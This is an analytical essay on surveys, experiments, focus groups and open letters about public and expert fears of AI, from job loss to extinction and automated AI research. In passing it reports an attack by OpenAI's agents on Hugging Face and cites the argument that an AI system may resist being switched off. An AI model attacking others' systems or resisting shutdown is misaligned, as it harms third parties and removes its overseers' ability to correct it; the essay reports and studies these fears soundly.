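The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll who worry about extinction don't necessarily expect it, just as you can worry about a house fire without expecting one. Pew's question about jobs measured expectation instead of worry. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Someone about to retire might expect this and still be calm about it. The similar percentages therefore don't show that people fear extinction and unemployment equally.

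Expecting job losses in general is also different from fearing for your own job. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but that most workers didn't expect to lose their own.

The wording of a question affects people's answers even when it asks for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, asked members of the public for the chance that humans would go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered with a percentage, but about one in 15 million among others who first saw examples of very rare events, such as being struck by lightning, and answered in the form "one in so many". Few people have had to tell a one-in-a-thousand danger from a one-in-a-million danger, and 1% looks like the smallest natural answer on a percentage scale. The same caution applies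 to any poll that reports the public's "probability of doom".

### Do people keep the worries apart?

When Quinnipiac asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports the same order in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted for CBS on 16–18 September 2026. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The Foundation for American Innovation asked voters to choose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

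Surveys can record the same person's fears differently, even if she answers truthfully and her views don't change. A bookkeeper might fear for her job, worry somewhat less about criminals using AI, and think there is a small chance that AI will one day escape human control. Quinnipiac would count her among both the 73% who are concerned about human survival and the 52% who are more concerned about people. Anthropic would record her as worried about job loss, but as worried about rogue AI only if she noticed that item. If asked to choose between the economy and human control, she would pick the economy. In an unprompted survey about extinction, she might not mention AI.

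When polls don't make people choose between worries about AI, the worries tend to go together. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. CBS found that people who think AI will take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. One fear may add to the other, or some people may distrust AI in general and answer every question about it pessimistically.

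Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota, mentioned fears of both job loss and a robot uprising when a reporter interviewed him about the AP-NORC poll. His "No. 1 concern" was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he pictured self-driving trucks going up and down the interstate day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. He said he didn't know where AI was going to land and could do nothing to control it, but he didn't say he expected a robot war.

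His two worries involve different machines, and he ranked one above the other, so he wasn't confusing them. He feels powerless in both. Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in focus groups with worried, politically active technology users, who saw AI's effect on the economy as part of a wider story about losing control. One participant from Illinois, who complained that rich people and "tech bros" saw only dollar signs, was describing a loss of control to employers and investors rather than to AI.

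"Control" has at least two other everyday meanings in polls. In Pew's June 2025 survey, a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure without human supervision. These answers are about personal choice and fair decisions, so counting them as fear that AI will escape its developers' control would greatly exaggerate how common that fear is.

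The polls are even less useful for distinguishing fear of a robot uprising from fear of self-improving AI. "Autonomous AI agents" doing harm, models that "act on their own" and "AI dominating humans" could all mean either an army of robots or a program running on rented computers. None of these questions is about AI building better AI, so someone who has only seen *The Terminator* would choose the same answer as someone who has read Good and Bostrom.

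People with different fears could support the same policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, which someone might want because they worry about scams, children's use of chatbots or human extinction.

### What has changed since 2018

Since 2021, Pew has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In June 2026, when it surveyed 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. Nearly all of that increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous. The total has barely moved since, but only because different age groups have moved in opposite directions:

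| Age | More concerned than excited, 2023 | More concerned than excited, 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 55% | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 51% | 66% | 74% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 47% | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 58% | 63% |

These figures from McClain and Park suggest that general unease about AI involves more than fear for jobs. The oldest group is the most concerned and the least likely to expect job losses. People aged 50 to 64 have become much less concerned since 2023, although slightly more of them now expect job losses than in 2024. Among people under 30, both concern and the expectation of job losses have risen sharply. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' views of AI became less favourable this year after improving for two years, with the biggest shift among young adults. US firms were hiring fewer beginners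 in jobs exposed to AI at the time, but the polls can't show whether young people were reacting to the job market, the news or something else.

Other questions show different trends. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. The figure was 53% in September, when 34% expected more good than harm. But the Foundation for American Innovation found voters almost evenly divided over whether AI would be more helpful (42%) or more harmful (39%) in the future, and the share who said AI worried them had fallen over three years. Part of the gap may come from asking about daily life instead of the future, since people can dislike how AI affects their daily lives and still hope it will lead to new medicines.

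Poll results are much closer when the questions are nearly the same. A Fox News poll in January 2026 found that 59% of voters thought AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share of adults at 63% in February, and AP-NORC found 64% in October.

There is no comparable series for fear of losing control. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe provided an early baseline with a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, published in 2019. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) notes that 12% feared catastrophic outcomes from very advanced AI. Zhang and Dafoe asked people what outcome they expected, and the 12% were those who chose the worst one offered, so comparing this figure with Quinnipiac's 73% does not establish a sixfold rise.

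Two accounts of Seismic's research also conflict. A forum post claims the foundation found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36%. Trippenbach and colleagues, some of whom work at Seismic, write that this concern has held steady at around 60% in various polls, and they cite Seismic's report as one of them. The foundation's press release gives no figure for loss of control, and the only 67% in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. Seismic ran the survey once, so it could have found a fall only by comparing its result with an earlier poll, which may have been worded differently. The conflict remains unresolved, and neither figure is a sound basis for saying that this fear has grown or faded.

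### How experts differ from the public

AI experts are less worried about jobs than the public is. In 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 members of the public in the US. It found that 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. It also found that 56% of the experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the country in that time, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were people who worked on AI or studied it, not labour economists, and many had a professional interest in its success.

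Experts also seem to connect likelihood and danger differently than the public does. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rated 71 possible developments in AI. The experts thought the developments were more likely but less risky, so their lower concern did not come from expecting AI to achieve little.

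Experts' answers about extinction are as sensitive to wording as everyone else's. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. It asked some of them for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Spelling out a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

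The same survey had an even larger inconsistency about work. AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. Quoting only one of these dates in an argument about jobs leaves out a conflicting forecast from the same survey.

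Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the questions don't specify how AI would cause extinction, how capable it would be or when. He also argues that talk of extinction distracts from the problems AI causes now. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The answers show that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but not whether two researchers who both write "5%" have the same danger in mind.

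Besides extinction, AI researchers worry about misinformation, growing inequality and authoritarian control, which *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) lists among their main concerns. Like the public, they take seriously the harm people might do with AI that works as intended.

Self-improvement is the worry that experts discuss most, but it almost never comes up in polls of the public. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at AI companies. The group is too small and too carefully chosen to represent the whole field.

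### Why experts disagree

Experts on AI risk and skilled forecasters give different estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median expert on AI risk put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, put it at 0.38%. Their estimates stayed far apart despite months of discussion and rewards for good arguments. It is hard to say whom to trust, because a record of predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and people who choose to study a danger usually believed in it beforehand. Both groups underestimated AI's progress. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which both had thought unlikely.

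The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read and argue for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. For very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics could imagine AI displacing humanity, but they expected it to take centuries, with time for people to respond.

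Severin Field looked for another explanation in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. He found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about survival and resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

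Field suggests that explaining the basic concepts better would help. It may, since it is hard to properly reject an argument you haven't heard. But his survey can't show that learning the concepts makes experts worry. Experts who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, while those who think of AI as a tool may see no need to study its survival instincts.

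## Experiments on how people react to each worry

Researchers can test whether learning about a danger makes people worry by randomly assigning what people read and then comparing the groups. Field's survey of AI experts couldn't test this. Some recent studies of AI use random assignment. Others are message tests and focus groups, which campaigners use to decide what to say.

The studies measure three reactions that are easy to confuse: whether a message makes people more concerned, which message they find more compelling, and whether they act. For example, a nurse might become more concerned about human extinction after reading a leaflet about it, find a leaflet about chatbots and children more compelling, and only ever sign a petition against a data centre at the end of her road. A study that measured just one of these reactions would be a poor guide to the other two.

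### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

According to the distraction argument, people who hear a lot about extinction will care less about the harms AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and the UK (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

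Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, including biased decisions and lost jobs. Participants still worried much more about these present harms, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

The experiments were large, and they did not come from a campaign group. Their main limit is that people can tick two worries on a questionnaire without having to choose between them. Newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time, so talk of extinction could push other harms off the agenda even if every reader still cared about both. Participants also read only a few headlines in one sitting, so the experiments can't show the effects of years of coverage.

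### Telling people when machines will take their jobs

Baobao Zhang, who ran the 2018 US survey with Dafoe, has since tested how people react to forecasts of when AI will be able to replace workers. In March 2024, she and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

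UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the forecasts made people slightly more worried overall but barely changed their estimates of when automation would come. Support for retraining, a universal basic income and other government responses stayed about the same. Only the 2060 forecast raised worry by a statistically significant amount on its own, though you might expect the nearest date to frighten people most. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable. The result could also be due to chance. With only about 600 people in each group, a small effect could reach significance in one group and just miss it in another.

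The university's headline overstates the experiment's results. Menon and Zhang measured how much a short text changed participants' worry, and that change could be tiny even if most participants were already worried.

An earlier British experiment gave people experience of AI instead of a forecast. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, had 1,041 working-age adults do three office tasks in July 2023, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. The researchers encouraged about half, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The ChatGPT group were no more afraid of losing their jobs and were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, yet they were more supportive of progressive social policies. The researchers attribute this to people expecting to gain from AI themselves but thinking others might lose.

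These political scientists and social policy researchers tested the theory they started with, that people want more protection when they feel more at risk, and the results did not fit it. But all the participants already had ChatGPT accounts when most people had never used it, and the 2023 version could do far less than today's AI agents. Someone who watched an agent finish a day's work in an hour might react differently.

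### Do human words make machines frightening?

Freire and colleagues suspect that everyday language encourages people to treat AI as if it had a mind, which might make an uprising easier to imagine. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues at New York University and Boston University tested the effect of such language on 815 US adults recruited online between January and May 2026.

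Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. In one version, an article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do". In the other, it said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Wording changes like this throughout the articles had little or no effect on whether people thought that humans might lose control of AI, that AI would replace human workers, or that it was good for society.

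The effect could still build up over years of reading. The articles were also neutral explanations of chatbots and recommendation systems, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to a sentence like "the AI is plotting to escape".

A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts barely changed, and the data on those views were about seven times more likely if the articles had no effect than if they had one. The results were inconclusive on whether the articles changed views about loss of control, a topic closer to what the articles covered.

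This part of the study is weaker because it compares people's answers before and after reading, without a comparable group that read something else. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also changed between the two surveys, which could account for some of the change in answers. The question about society stayed the same, so that result is easier to trust. Together with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, it suggests that a frightening text can make people gloomier about AI without making them more or less worried about jobs.

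Some evidence also suggested that people who had read the catastrophic articles later described a chatbot in more human terms. Fear may therefore encourage human-sounding language more than the other way around.

Explaining what AI is may affect people's views more than changing a few verbs does. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people each read one of five short definitions of AI as a way to find patterns in data. Two of the definitions made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious, and one of those two didn't mention consciousness. The institute, a US non-profit that advises on how to talk about social issues, asked its questions straight after the definition, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read.

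### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience's answers before and after a talk and discussion, where people spend longer with an argument than they do when reading headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments.

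About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by six percentage points, from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people could only choose among the seven ranges.

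| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers changed their estimates most, which gives some support to Field's idea that explaining the basic concepts changes minds. But if familiarity reliably led to worry, people who already knew the arguments well should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, and they did not. The expert row is based on two people who changed their answers, so it shows very little.

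One of the two authors was the evening's speaker, who leads an organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. The study had no comparison group, and its participants had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title. Some may have given the answer they thought others in the room expected. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unconvinced listeners were less likely to answer the second, the rise would look larger than it was.

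### Choosing the best of four messages

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician. They work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they favour mobilising the public to demand AI regulation. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each person saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

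Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk did worst. They came last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at separating messages that would all get high marks on an ordinary rating scale, but it can only rank them against each other. Someone who would gladly sign a petition on all four subjects and someone who would ignore them all must both call one message the least compelling. The last-place ranking of messages about extinction therefore doesn't show that they have no effect, and it is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that they raise concern.

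With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can also lower the whole theme's average score. This happened to mental health, where a message from someone whose AI therapist had made them "doubt what's even real" did badly. Without it, the theme's average was about zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Better writing might have raised the score for existential risk too.

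Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons why it did so badly. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The second reason would apply most directly to self-improving AI, because that worry depends on compounding progress. But the researchers say they have no direct evidence that these explanations hold for AI. Like the polls, their test doesn't separate self-improving AI from a robot uprising, so it can't show which story people found unconvincing, or whether they were just more interested in something else.

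Google search data give a rough idea of how people react outside studies, though searches show curiosity about the news more than a willingness to campaign. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when prominent researchers and executives signed a statement about extinction risk, but remained very low. In August 2025, after news coverage of a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot, searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

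### A real incident replaces the experts' warnings

Focus groups held in 2026 suggest that people find a catastrophe easier to believe in when something like its first step has already happened. The research firm Engagious played scripts about AI risk to conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

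The first-round script used warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect".

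The story also reminded participants of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot*, *Mission: Impossible*, particular episodes of *Star Trek*, and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks and other machines start killing people. Engagious accepts that the new script may have prompted these comparisons by referring to "science fiction" and "Hollywood", so they don't show that people always picture a robot uprising when they hear about disobedient software.

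For the same reason, we can't attribute the whole change between the two rounds to the incident. The script had dropped the executives, added the attack and acknowledged the resemblance to films. It had also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is "dehumanizing", which scored much better. The report omits the number of participants and the source of funding. The research's stated aim was to find a persuasive case for safety rules, so it is closer to advertising research than to a neutral study.

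Engagious recommends a script that starts with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moves on to the attack on Hugging Face, and only then raises catastrophe. It is meant to use the trust gained from familiar concerns to introduce unfamiliar ones. This may work, but it could also mislead listeners into thinking that unemployment and rogue AI are stages of one process. Participants in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so it may not have been necessary to persuade them of one to win their support.

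### From concern to a signature

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, reportedly published results from a trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and then said how willing they were to act. On an index of that willingness, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The trial is the only one of these studies said to have counted a political act, with more than a quarter of participants reportedly signing a real petition for AI regulation.

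The trial's results are provisional because these figures come from a forum post, not Social Change Lab's own report, and the same post contains the disputed claim about Seismic's findings on loss of control. The post also omits how the index works, so a score of 58 doesn't necessarily mean that 58% of people were willing to act. It doesn't include the number of signatures that followed each harm either, so the petition shows that people who had read about AI would sign something, but not which worry persuaded them.

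Social Change Lab isn't neutral either. In an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025), it offered its research as a source of insights for a future AI safety movement. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promises evidence that campaigners and their funders can use immediately. Its founder worked extensively with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent donors include the Climate Emergency Fund. These ties don't mean it tilted the trial towards environmental harm. The researchers reportedly assigned people at random and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to arrange a result. But they still had to write the text about each harm, and a vivid text can do better than a dull one whatever the subject.

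Jobs came first in the American test but scored only 58 in the British trial, which looks like a contradiction:

| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab (as reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Country | US | Britain |
| What people did | Picked the most and least compelling of four messages | Read about harms, then said how willing they were to act |
| Environmental harm | Not included | First (100) |
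| Jobs | First | Middle (58) |
| Extinction | Last | Last (14) |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the different options they offered. Environmental harm, such as a data centre's use of water and electricity, could not rank above jobs in the American test because it was not an option. Jobs ranked well above extinction in both studies.

The rest may come from the difference between finding a message compelling and acting on it. In their focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A worker who thinks this way could choose the message about jobs every time and still respond by taking a course rather than signing a petition. If a data centre is planned nearby, the same worker has a specific decision to oppose and a council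 that can reverse it. Anger was reportedly the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial, and people may find it easier to be angry at a developer than at a labour market trend.

This explanation is incomplete, because the American test also asked about messages that would lead people to act. National circumstances may also matter. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and the cost of living made Americans especially receptive to messages about jobs. To separate these causes, a study would have to give Americans and Britons the same texts, including text on environmental harm, and count the signatures for each.

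## Open letters and disputes among those who raise the alarm

The wording of an open letter is evidence of which worries its signatories were willing to express together in public. It is weaker evidence of what any one of them fears most, because people can sign the same sentence for different reasons.

### Jobs and control side by side in 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter whose signatories asked only for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed it at first, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Thousands more followed, and the request was mild enough that people who now disagree sharply could all sign. The signatories of the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*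 (2015) include Hinton and Yudkowsky, as well as LeCun, who thinks their fears are misplaced. Brynjolfsson, who went on to measure AI's effect on young workers, also signed, as did the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

The letter mentions neither unemployment nor loss of control. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) cover both in separate sections of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the longer document that came with it. They first ask in what order machines will take over jobs, how this will affect wages, and whether policies such as a basic income would help. Since unemployment usually makes people unhappy and isolated, they also ask what allows some groups, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today, to flourish without needing to work.

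Control first appears as an ordinary engineering problem, such as how a self-driving car should hand over to its driver. The long-term topics include Omohundro's argument that a system may resist being switched off, and the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Self-improving AI also raises a mathematical problem. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but a system that relies on such proofs can't use them in the obvious way to verify a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, because Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

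Russell and colleagues quote a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers who were sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research on the behaviour of complex systems. They compare spending on such research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. Someone could reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still support all the proposed research on wages.

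### Four questions and a six-month pause

Eight years later, another Future of Life Institute letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), put the worries into a single paragraph. It asked whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, and whether we should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones", develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. The letter called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs didn't act quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium.

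More than 27,000 people had signed the letter by early May 2023. They included Bengio, Russell and Omohundro, but also the economist Daron Acemoglu and Andrew Yang, who had run for US president on a promise of a basic income. Each of them could find a concern they shared in the letter's four questions.

The proposed pause suits some of the questions much better than others. Six months would have given experts time to write safety rules for the next generation of models, but employers could have kept replacing people with GPT-4. The only request that deals directly with lost jobs is the last item in a long list, a call for well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research* (Goldfarb, 2024), an economist's slides about the letter, lists open questions about productivity, inequality, fake media and market power, but none about a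 machine that people can't switch off.

No leading lab paused. Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had registered a rival AI company, xAI, that same month.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

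The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to open up discussion. The text no longer mentioned jobs or described how AI might kill everyone, so someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI's help could sign it as readily as someone who expects an intelligence explosion.

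### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's next big statement, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, asked for much more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The demand concerns control, but its introduction lists concerns that range from "human economic obsolescence" through lost freedoms to extinction. Russell, who signed, called the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

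The Center for AI Safety described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Nolan's (2025) headline, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, gives an idea of the range. Altman and Amodei, who had both signed the sentence about extinction, did not sign this letter. By 2026, it had more than 134,000 signatures.

Their comments in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), show how differently people could understand the same demand. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore objected to smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control". Prince Harry wanted AI to serve humanity instead of replacing it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that groom children and make "zillions of dollars serving ads", which they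 could do with today's AI.

The institute also overstated public support. In its poll, 5% of Americans favoured the present situation, described in the poll as unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But people can want regulation without opposing superintelligence, and some of the 95% may have had no opinion. A better figure from the same poll is the 64% who thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

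### Two letters in July 2026

In the summer of 2026, economists and AI company employees each published a letter about the worry closest to their work. *We Must Act Now* came from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. More than 200 experts signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The signatories warned that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and called for action on risks such as mass job displacement. The newsletter notes that some of them had previously been sceptical of large effects.

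*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A copy of the list shows that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). By early August it had 1,324 signatories, including Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

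In the open letter quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the signatories say that AI could help create a much better future, but that nothing guarantees it. They say the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that the tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Employees could sign whether they saw no need to slow down yet or wanted to stop the next day. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

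| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Worries in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Research priorities (2015) | More research | Jobs, control and intelligence explosion, all in the attached document |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Six months without training models above GPT-4 | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by AI, loss of control |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | A global priority | Extinction, with no cause given |
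| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | A conditional prohibition | Control, with economic obsolescence and extinction in the introduction |
| *We Must Act Now* (July 2026) | Action on economic effects | Mass job displacement |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Tools for slowing automated AI development | Automated AI research that speeds up progress |

No robots revolt in any of them. The "nonhuman minds" of the pause letter come closest.

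### Ethics against safety

The pause letter also drew public attention to an older dispute between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers. Ethics researchers mostly study what companies and governments do with AI now, such as discriminating against applicants or watching people without their consent. Safety researchers mostly study loss of control and catastrophic misuse. The two groups tend to have different funders and go to different conferences. Both discuss job loss, but ethics researchers look at workers who are losing out today, while safety researchers are more likely to discuss a future in which nobody's work is needed.

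Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the best-known ethics researchers, wrote the 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It criticised the race to build ever larger language models, and Gebru left Google in a dispute over it. The pause letter cites the paper first among its evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The four replied within days that they had warned against attributing such intelligence to programs.

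They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic images. But they thought its talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from companies that exploit workers, take people's data and concentrate power. In their view, the danger comes from what people choose to do with AI, so regulators should make companies disclose how they build their systems and answer for the results.

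In a June 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors made the related argument that stories of doom encourage countries to race each other to build AI, which benefits technology companies. They also thought these stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation while other people went unheard. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial.

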